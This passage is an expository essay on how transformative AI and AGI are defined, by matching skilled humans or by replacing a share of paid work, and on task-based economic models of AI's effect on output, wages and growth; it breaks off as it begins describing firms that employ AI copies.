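# Defining transformative AI by how much work it can replace or by whether it beats human experts

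## Two ways to say when AI becomes transformative

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly means AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Both terms need a rule for deciding when such AI has arrived, and most of these rules set one of two kinds of threshold. AI meets an individual-skill threshold when it matches or beats a person of a stated standard (average, expert, or best in the world) on stated abilities. It meets an aggregate-substitution threshold when it can do, or does, a stated share of the work in an economy.

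In late 2026, whether the same AI systems count as transformative can depend on which family of definitions is used. AI has proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, so it has passed almost any human standard in that field. Most measures of employment have changed little. Both can be true because a proof is evidence of what a system can do on one kind of problem, while employment counts reflect what employers have so far done with such systems at current prices and under existing laws and habits.

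Comparing the rules requires a few terms from labour economics. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, reviews contracts, meets clients and argues in court. Automation means that AI does the task itself, while augmentation means that AI makes the worker who does the task more productive. Exposure is a score for how much AI could affect a task or an occupation, whether through automation or augmentation. A lawyer's score may be high because AI will take over contract review, or because AI will help the lawyer review twice as many contracts. The feasible share is the share of work that AI could do at acceptable quality and at lower cost than people, and the performed share is the share that AI actually does.

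### Matching a person

The best-known skill scale, from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and grades performance against people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the levels. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The comparison with skilled adults matters a good deal because the median translator is much better at translation than the median adult, who may speak only one language.

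On this scale, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a narrow Virtuoso, while the general systems of about 2024 had only reached "Emerging", the level below Competent. That placement is out of date because the models have since improved greatly, but an objection to the scale itself has held up better. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for recognising only "narrow" and "general" systems, and proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. A two-way split gives little of the information about breadth that someone interested in the economy would want from a skill scale.

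*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100, and 100 means AGI.

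OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are more useful for showing how the scale works than where AI stands. Because the score is a sum, a strength in one ability can hide a weakness in another, except at the threshold of 100, which requires full marks on everything. A model that learned nothing from its first week in a job could still score 90, but an employer might not regard it as 90% of a worker.

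Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI". They leave out physical skills and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. They also test general abilities rather than the specialised know-how that employers pay for. A system that met their definition would resemble a bright graduate who has yet to learn a trade, so the definition seems a poor basis for a labour forecast.

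Some definitions set the human standard much higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human review, lists one that forecasters call "top-human-Expert-Dominating AI". A system qualifies if it is at least as good as the top people in each profession at nearly every kind of mental work, including learning new skills. The report equates this with the capacity to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources". At this standard, the two kinds of definition are nearly equivalent. The remaining difference is mostly about resources, since a system could be better than every accountant but too expensive to replace any of them.

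### Replacing a share of the work

Holden Karnofsky developed the term "transformative AI" while choosing priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives two definitions. One compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways.

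Later writers tend to remember the labour route. It requires AI systems that can do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. AI could also qualify in two ways that don't require anyone to lose a job. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives a revolution of that size, or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of one.

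Karnofsky preferred a broader definition because AI might change the world by outperforming people in a few fields while lacking many ordinary human abilities. A definition requiring human-likeness would exclude such AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that "human-level AI" and "AGI" imply that only human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve much concern. The founding definition of transformative AI is therefore only partly a threshold for how much human work AI can replace overall. Karnofsky also granted that meeting the detailed definition does not strictly imply meeting the historical one. He predicted that AI able to do half the world's paid work would "quite likely" bring about a revolution, and this prediction needs evidence.

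OpenAI's 2018 charter combines both kinds of definition. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which includes both a level of skill (outperforming humans) and a share of work ("most"). The charter does not specify which humans, how to measure "most", or whether the systems must be cheaper than the people they outperform. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI and more on present questions of power.

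Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a more concrete rule in a July 2025 podcast interview, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). An employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the "economic Turing test" for that job, an idea Mann credits to others. The rule applies this test to a basket of jobs, weighted by the money paid for each, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods. AI counts as transformative when machines can pass the test for jobs that account for about half of that money.

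Mann introduced this test to see whether AI is transforming society, but a machine can pass it for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, before any firm has reorganised around the result. Mann acknowledged this, adding that institutions are slow to change and that the exact threshold matters little. The test's aggregate threshold comes from adding up individual comparisons, each based on one hiring decision.

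OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once defined AGI by profit rather than by skills or jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that, according to leaked documents, ChatGPT had to generate $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare AGI, at which point Microsoft would lose the benefit of OpenAI's further work. The paper points out that nobody had settled how to attribute profit to the AI, and that such a clause can reward delay and vagueness. The clause seems to have lost its force. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", under a total cap, and that its own licence to OpenAI's models would run through 2032. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* described the quoted phrase as an apparent reference to the old AGI clause. Profit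 would also have been a poor measure, since a company can earn $100 billion from a product that doesn't replace any workers.

### What a definition has to settle

Most of the disagreement between these definitions comes from a handful of choices, several of which their wording leaves open.

| Definition | Human comparison | What counts, and with what weights | Cost | Ability or use | Base year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
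| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Median skilled adult | Most tasks, mainly cognitive; weights open | Not counted | Ability | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities, 10% each | Not counted | Ability | None |
| Karnofsky, labour route | People now doing the jobs | All paid tasks, by number of jobs or by wages | About that of employing people | Ability | 2016 |
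| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | "Economically valuable work"; weights open | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Mann's test | A worker the employer would hire | A basket of jobs, by pay | Left to the employer | Ability, shown in a trial | None |

The human comparison is the choice that people most often leave vague. Fletcher and Khan compared the companies' definitions and found that a phrase such as "at least as capable as humans" could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over all humanity. Some discussions compare one system with many people at once. AI could meet one of these standards years before it meets another.

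The kind of work a definition counts also matters. A cognitive test leaves out nursing, building and cooking, so a system could pass it and still be unable to do much of the world's work. Karnofsky's labour route counts all full-time jobs worldwide, including physical ones. The charter's wording seems to include physical work too, though "most" might allow a system to reach the threshold without doing any, depending on how much of the total value comes from work that can be done at a computer.

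Whether an AI counts as transformative can depend on whether jobs are weighted by pay. Imagine ten workers, nine of whom earn $20,000 a year while the tenth earns $220,000. An AI that can do only the tenth worker's job covers 10% of the jobs and 55% of the pay. It would pass Mann's threshold and the wage version of Karnofsky's, but it would barely count toward a threshold based on the number of jobs. Weighting by pay is better for estimating lost income and the value of output, while counting jobs is better for estimating how many people have to find something else to do.

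The threshold also depends on the year the task list is taken from. Karnofsky used 2016, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a threshold common among forecasters that requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. If people move into new work whenever AI takes over the old, and the list is updated to match, AI's share may never reach 50%, however much has changed. With a fixed list, AI could meet the threshold by taking over most of the jobs of 2016, even if everyone were busy with jobs that did not exist then and the unemployment figures showed no transformation.

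The choice between counting the work AI could do and the work it actually does probably affects the timing most. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; then firms and other users deploy it; then productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Most aggregate definitions don't fit neatly into one stage, because they count what AI could do, which, as Aguilera Briones observes, is hard to establish without deployment. For example, an insurer would have to try using AI as a claims adjuster before anyone could be certain that it can do the job at an acceptable cost.

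### The case for each family

The great advantage of a skill threshold is that a laboratory can test a new model against it before any customer has seen the model, and the result does not depend on whether firms have rewritten their procedures. For some dangers this is decisive. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow capabilities, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is in wide use. Labour and education policy can follow changes in the economy, where there is more time to observe and adjust. Sarma and colleagues also caution that a system may be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology long before it counts as AGI under any definition, which is a problem for general skill thresholds too.

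Defenders of substitution reply that a test score is at best a proxy. People care about AGI largely because of its effect on work, so they argue for measuring that effect directly. Aguilera Briones regards this as the strongest argument for economic definitions, but also gives the main objection to it: economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace workers because it is cheap and runs at enormous scale, without matching human thought in any interesting sense. Machine translation, for example, could take over the market for appliance manuals while still making mistakes no professional would make. A system can also match human thought in an area where there is no labour market, and even one that outdoes every living mathematician would compete for rather few jobs.

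The objection holds only when someone treats a labour measure as a measure of intelligence. A definition meant to predict disruption should include cases like the appliance manuals, which a skill threshold would miss.

Aguilera Briones then scored families of AGI definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on a test's outcome, whether breadth is essential to the definition, whether it is explicit about autonomy, how precisely it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether the rule stays comparable over time. The economic family, with OpenAI's charter as its example, received "partial" on all five. The approach of Hendrycks and colleagues received three "highs" and two "partials". The loose claim that AI already beats people at many tasks scored worst, with four "lows", largely because whoever makes the claim also picks the tasks and the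 people.

Aguilera Briones then applied the families of definitions to one such claim, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could meet a performance definition but not pass the ten-ability test. Judging it by the economic definitions would require data on how much labour AI had replaced. The scores are one author's judgments, which no second rater has checked, so I would not rely on any single score.

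Aguilera Briones designed the scoring criteria for adjudication, which means settling in public whether a system has crossed a line on which a contract or regulation depends. A definition meant for forecasting would benefit from being tied to measurable trends, even if it made a poor legal standard. One meant to trigger protective action early would have to tolerate false alarms that a court could not accept. The "partials" for economic substitution are therefore weak evidence about how well it predicts disruption, and the ten-ability test could still be a poor early alarm despite its "highs".

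## Economic models that turn a share of tasks into output and wages

Karnofsky predicted that AI able to do half the world's paid work would quite likely bring about a revolution. Economists can examine this kind of prediction with a task-based model, which calculates output, wages and jobs from the share of work that machines can do. Joseph Zeira set out its formal structure in 1998. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended it, adding new tasks for people to take up as machines take over old ones. People who disagree sharply about AI and growth often use much the same model with different numbers.

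### How a task passes to a machine

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, treats the economy's output as a combination of many tasks. Either labour or capital, which includes the computers that run AI, can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

Suppose a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews four contracts in that time, or $25 a contract. If an AI costs $30 a contract, including computing, checking and correcting, the lawyer keeps the work. If it costs $5, the AI does it. All the tasks in the economy can be ranked this way, from those where machines have the greatest cost advantage over people to those where they have the least. Machines do the tasks up to the point where the two costs are equal and people do the rest, and progress in AI moves that point.

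The point also shifts with wages and the price of capital. If demand for AI made computers so expensive that automating some tasks no longer saved money, firms would give that work back to people.

In this model, an AI's ability to outperform experts matters only if it lowers the cost of acceptable work. An AI that reviews contracts better than any senior partner, at $30 per contract, has no effect unless clients will pay extra for the better review. If a mediocre AI can review a contract for $5 and its mistakes are tolerable, it takes over the task.

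### A worked example

In the middle of three scenarios for 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 30% of tasks, weighted by what employers paid for them in 2024. Firms use AI 40% of the time when those tasks come up, so it performs 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the work. The 30% is roughly a feasible share, although it includes tasks where AI only assists, and the 12% is a performed share.

Each time firms use AI, the cost of the work falls by 0.45 log points. That leaves it at e^(−0.45), or 64%, of what it was. Labour receives 60% of all income in the model, so the saving on labour's tasks has to be multiplied by 0.6 to get its effect on the whole economy:

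0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, therefore rises by about 3%. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of an efficient economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of spending.

The sum is the same whether AI automates the work or augments the worker, but the distribution of income differs. When AI automates a task, everything that employers used to pay people for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only a cent cheaper. The average wage in this example would still end up 5.5% higher than without AI if computers and other equipment were available in any quantity at an unchanged price. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital arrives more slowly, so its price rises and the wage gain shrinks to 1.9%.

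They also describe a much worse case with the same reach, use and cost saving, and with no change in any measure of the AI's skill or in the share of work it performs. Here AI automates 90% of the work it touches instead of 75%, people get no new tasks, displaced workers have more trouble changing occupation, and capital is scarcer. GDP is still 7.2% higher in 2030, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Fully compensating workers in cognitive occupations for their lost income would take 84% of the economy's gains.

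### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI affects 14% of tasks, and firms use it in 10% of instances of those tasks, so it performs a little over 1% of the work. The results below are for the start of 2030. "Cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
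| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of work AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving, log points | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
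| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive unemployment (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so the middle column is not a best guess. GDP rises by more than productivity because AI attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would otherwise have been.

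The extreme scenario comes close to Karnofsky's threshold of half of all wages, though his threshold covers the whole world and requires the AI to work unaided. The scenario gives some support to his prediction, because growth of 15% a year would have no peacetime precedent in the United States. But the model's results depend only on the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the share of occasions on which firms use it. If AI could help with half of all tasks and firms used it a fifth of the time, it would perform 10% of the work, and the result would look more like the substantial scenario. A threshold for what AI could do therefore predicts disruption poorly without a forecast of how much firms will use it.

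The unemployment rate is not a dependable sign of disruption either. If wages in cognitive occupations adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed. The forecast for the average wage is also sensitive to the supply of capital, ranging from 9.2% below the path without AI when capital is scarce to 30.1% above it when capital is unlimited at the old price.

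Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the additional output goes to owners of capital. Electricians and nursing aides do well because AI has made their work relatively scarce. They would do less well if the model included better robots, and this omission is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

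*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the same arithmetic, multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on them, and estimates a small gain. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces the share to two earlier studies. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu counts 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. MIT Sloan puts the share of tasks that AI could profitably perform within ten years at about 5%, and the resulting gain in GDP at around 1%.

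Acemoglu puts the increase in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over the decade. Dividing that by 4.6% implies an average saving of about 14%. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios fit the same form once the 0.6 for labour's share of income is included in the saving:

- Acemoglu: 4.6% of work × a 14% saving = about 0.7%
- Modest scenario: 4% × 18% = about 0.7%
- Extreme scenario: 30% × 48% = about 14%

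The gain in the extreme scenario is roughly twenty times Acemoglu's because AI performs six to seven times as much work and saves three to four times as much on each piece. Neither difference comes from a disagreement about economic theory. Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% for the share of tasks now looks low because its two inputs date from 2023 and 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. The modest scenario reaches about his ten-year gain by 2030.

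Other economists have applied their own estimates to Acemoglu's framework. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1.

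*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different complaint, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Faster research is an obvious candidate. Korinek and colleagues include it and find that the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. But better research in their model does not make AI better at taking over tasks, so they haven't settled how much faster research matters.

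### Tasks that hold up the rest

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes but is unreliable for AI that does most of the work in an economy, because the result then depends heavily on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures this. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other task, but their relative spending on it falls.

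When σ is below one, doing more of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with two waiters can't serve many more dinners by adding a thousand free cooks. Waiting tables is then a bottleneck task, which economists also call a weak link. With σ above one, the extra cooks could make up for the missing waiters, and an unlimited number of cooks would produce unlimited output.

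In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3. They base this on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. σ should be lower than this overall measure, which also includes firms' freedom to reassign tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and acknowledge that some estimates for occupations are above one.

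The share of income going to computers suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and if replacement were easy, that share should have soared. In American private business, it rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. Businesses use vastly more computing than they did, but its price has fallen so far that they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

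Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines become infinitely productive at everything software now does. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. GDP rises by 2% if σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ = 0.3. If machines instead become infinitely productive at cognitive work that earns a third of GDP, GDP rises by half if σ = 0.5 and by less than a fifth if σ = 0.3. These gains are one-off and calculated with everything else held fixed, but they imply that going from very good to superhuman at a task adds little to output when other tasks are scarce.

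The same reasoning applies to research. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, a volume of conference papers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise work by Benjamin Jones showing that AI covering many research tasks matters more than superintelligence at a few. Even with unlimited intelligence, research would still have to wait for physical experiments and regulatory approval. For predicting growth, this favours definitions that measure the range of tasks AI can do.

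### Why 50%, 90% and 100% differ so much

A simple calculation shows how far automation could raise output if AI cost nothing. Imagine an economy without capital, in which L workers are spread evenly over many equally important tasks. If a worker makes one unit of any task, total output is L. The standard formula for combining tasks is

Y = [sum of y^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, y is the output of a single task, and the tasks' weights add up to one.

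Now let a share β of the tasks become free and unlimited, and let everyone who did them move to the remaining tasks. For σ below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so an infinite y contributes zero to the sum and the free tasks drop out. The same L workers are now spread over a share 1−β of the tasks, which gives each of these L/(1−β) units. The formula becomes

Y = [(1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−β)^(1/(σ−1))

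Output therefore grows by a factor of (1−β)^(1/(σ−1)). Part of the increase, a factor of 1/(1−β), comes from having more workers on each remaining task. The rest comes from using more of the free tasks to partly make up for the scarce ones, a substitution that becomes impossible as σ approaches zero. If the displaced workers could not move to other tasks and stayed idle, only this second part would remain.

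| Share of tasks made free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no finite ceiling | no finite ceiling | no finite ceiling | no finite ceiling |

These numbers are upper limits on how much freeing the tasks can raise output by itself. The actual effect would be smaller because AI uses chips and electricity, a redundant accountant can't immediately become a plumber, and plumbers need tools. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the work and GDP rises by about a third, while the formula with σ = 0.5 would allow output to double. This comparison is loose because the scenario's economy includes capital and the formula's doesn't. The limits also leave out any later improvement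 in the tasks people still do, which could raise output further.

Each halving of the work left to people multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, which is four when σ is 0.5. Going from 90% to 95% automation therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as going from zero to 50%. A forecaster who treats a 50% threshold as halfway to full automation will badly underestimate how much of the effect is still to come.

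The formula also helps assess Karnofsky's prediction. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, notes that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Under the formula, a twentyfold increase is possible only if free AI covers 78% of tasks at σ = 0.5, 88% at σ = 0.3 and 95% as σ nears zero, so half is not enough at any of these values. AI doing half the work could still bring a comparable change if output doubled or quadrupled within a few years, or if the new wealth paid for further automation, but the argument would then depend heavily on the speed or the further automation.

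Wages in this simple economy rise exactly as fast as output, because automated tasks are done for free and workers receive all the income. The labour share is 100% even when 99% of tasks are automated. At that point, people do only 1% of the tasks on the old list, but they do all the work if tasks are weighted by current pay.

### What changes when machines can do everything

At 100%, labour stops being a bottleneck. More machines can then produce more output, including more machines, without waiting for more people. Jones and Tonetti describe an economy whose output is its capital stock K multiplied by B, the productivity of capital. In their calibration, the economy invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital each year to wear and tear. Capital then grows at a rate of

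0.20 × B − 0.05

If a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the growth rate is 3%. If machines improve until a dollar of capital produces 80 cents, the growth rate rises to 11%, and at $1.60 it reaches 27%. It keeps rising as long as machines improve. But when people are still needed for some tasks, adding machines without adding people lowers the output of each machine, which stops the acceleration.

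If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Capital's share of income falls to zero, whereas under full automation it rises to 100%. Automating the last 3% of tasks therefore affects the long-run division of income more than automating the first 97%.

Korinek summarises scenarios that he and Donghyun Suh published in 2024, in which AGI arrives after either 5 or 20 years. Output grows more than tenfold over a 20-year simulation. Labour's income rises at first, then falls to near zero. If AI instead automates tasks only gradually, as in past decades, wages keep rising.

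Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. Once AI can do all work, a person's pay depends on the computing power needed to do the same job. If replacing a bookkeeper takes computing power that could otherwise earn $30,000 a year, the bookkeeper can earn up to $30,000. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI. But they stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income still goes to zero as computing power grows. Because these models disagree about the level of wages, they are a better guide to labour's share of income.

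Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for putting the definition in economic terms. The definition sets the threshold at 100% of work but puts no limit on cost, so an economy could reach it even if no employer found it worthwhile to replace anyone. In Restrepo's model, the disruption comes later, as computing becomes abundant.

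### Whether growth would explode

The case for explosive growth is that more output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output further. Korinek adds the historical argument that land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution, labour has been the bottleneck since, and AI could make labour reproducible as well.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks may prevent this if automation is incomplete. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has across American business. If every industry's machines improve as quickly as those of the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060,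 unless some essential tasks always require people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result suggests that something outside the model, such as energy or raw materials, would have to limit growth.

Whether growth explodes in their model depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Above one, growth explodes. Their slow case has Φ = 0.95 and their fast case 2.06. They also give a rough formula for Φ:

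(0.5% + automation rate/(1−σ)) / 3%

The automation rate is the fraction of the tasks people still do that machines take over each year, 1.7% in the slow case. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives about 1. With σ = 0.5, the value chosen by Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, and the other numbers unchanged, it gives 1.3, well within the range that implies explosive growth. The automation rate is hardly more certain than σ, since Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in past decades, a measurement they call "heroic".

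On the opposing side, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this point. Some critics accept weak links but expect them to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones does.

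Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. But keeping a task for people doesn't necessarily hold back growth. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its price rises without limit, and calls other work supplementary. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while football is supplementary because an economy could become a thousand times richer with the same number of footballers. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that every task is a bottleneck, so their warning about the last few per cent of tasks is convincing only for tasks that are in fact bottlenecks.

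Restrepo finds no growth explosion even when every bottleneck is automated, because output grows as fast as computing power, whose growth rate his model takes as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes because a richer economy can buy more capital and more research. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the bottleneck to move to physical capital, such as computers and robots, whose owners would eventually receive almost all income. They add that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers over office workers, as in the extreme scenario. On balance, the case that bottlenecks will slow growth for some years is much stronger than the case that they will do so forever.

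### The numbers that the models need

Task-based models are good at identifying which quantities matter: how much work AI can do, how often firms use it, how much it saves, whether it automates or augments, how many new tasks people get, and how easily capital and displaced workers adjust. For large changes, σ also matters. The models can't supply these values. Korinek and colleagues base their starting points on data, but their 2030 values for AI's reach, use and savings are assumptions. They also say that nobody can yet estimate precisely how quickly workers displaced by AI will find new jobs, because AI hasn't displaced enough of them.

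Employment and GDP figures will be slow to show which path the economy is on. Nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, an economy heading for full automation and one that will always need people look the same for 75 years.

The models are even less useful for judging strategic danger. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, and a system that carried out a devastating cyberattack might perform almost none of the economy's work. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could make its harms arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can cause large losses. An AI with one superhuman skill, such as software engineering, could be enough for someone to hack the financial system. A threshold based on the share of work would probably miss that AI, though a skill threshold might catch it.

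Skill thresholds have the opposite weakness in predicting output and wages. If AI beats every expert at a task, an economist can add that task to the list of those AI might affect, but would still need to know the task's share of the wage bill, what acceptable work costs when AI does it, and how often people use AI for it.

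## Why outperforming a person need not replace a worker

The task-based models compare a machine with a worker one task at a time. But customers buy from firms, which combine people who are good at different things. An AI could therefore outperform most workers individually and still lose business to a company that employs them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models an economy in which people and AI systems sort themselves into competing firms.

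Capability can be divided into competence and coordination. Competence is skill at productive tasks, and more of it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. People coordinate less well in large groups because their attention is limited, details get lost when work changes hands, and they consider their own careers. Copies of one AI model can pass each other their complete working state, so they may not have the same limits.

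### Fourteen people

The paper's main example is an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and both score 0.75 at coordination. A coordinator scores 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination.

If a and b are a firm's average coding and writing skills, its competence is

2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This is a harmonic mean, which a low score drags down. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues chose for the whole economy. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 2/(1/5 + 1/5) = 5, even though no member has improved at either task.

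For a firm of m workers with average coordination c, output per worker is

competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from having more colleagues to coordinate with. To find the best size, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to m and set the result to zero:

1.75/(1+m)² − (1−c)/(1+m) = 0

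m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

The best firm size is six people at c = 0.75 and 34 at c = 0.95. When c is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Doubling everyone's competence would double output without making firms larger, because the best size doesn't depend on competence.

The twelve specialists form two balanced firms of six, and each specialist produces 13.8 units. At a price of 0.3 per unit, each earns 4.13, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI. Coders in a firm with no writers would earn 1.49. When the coordinators join, the best team becomes three coders, three writers and one coordinator. Specialists then earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41, even though coordinators would score lowest on any test of individual task skills.

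### Adding AI

Firms can now run as many copies of an AI as they like. Imas and colleagues define four regimes:

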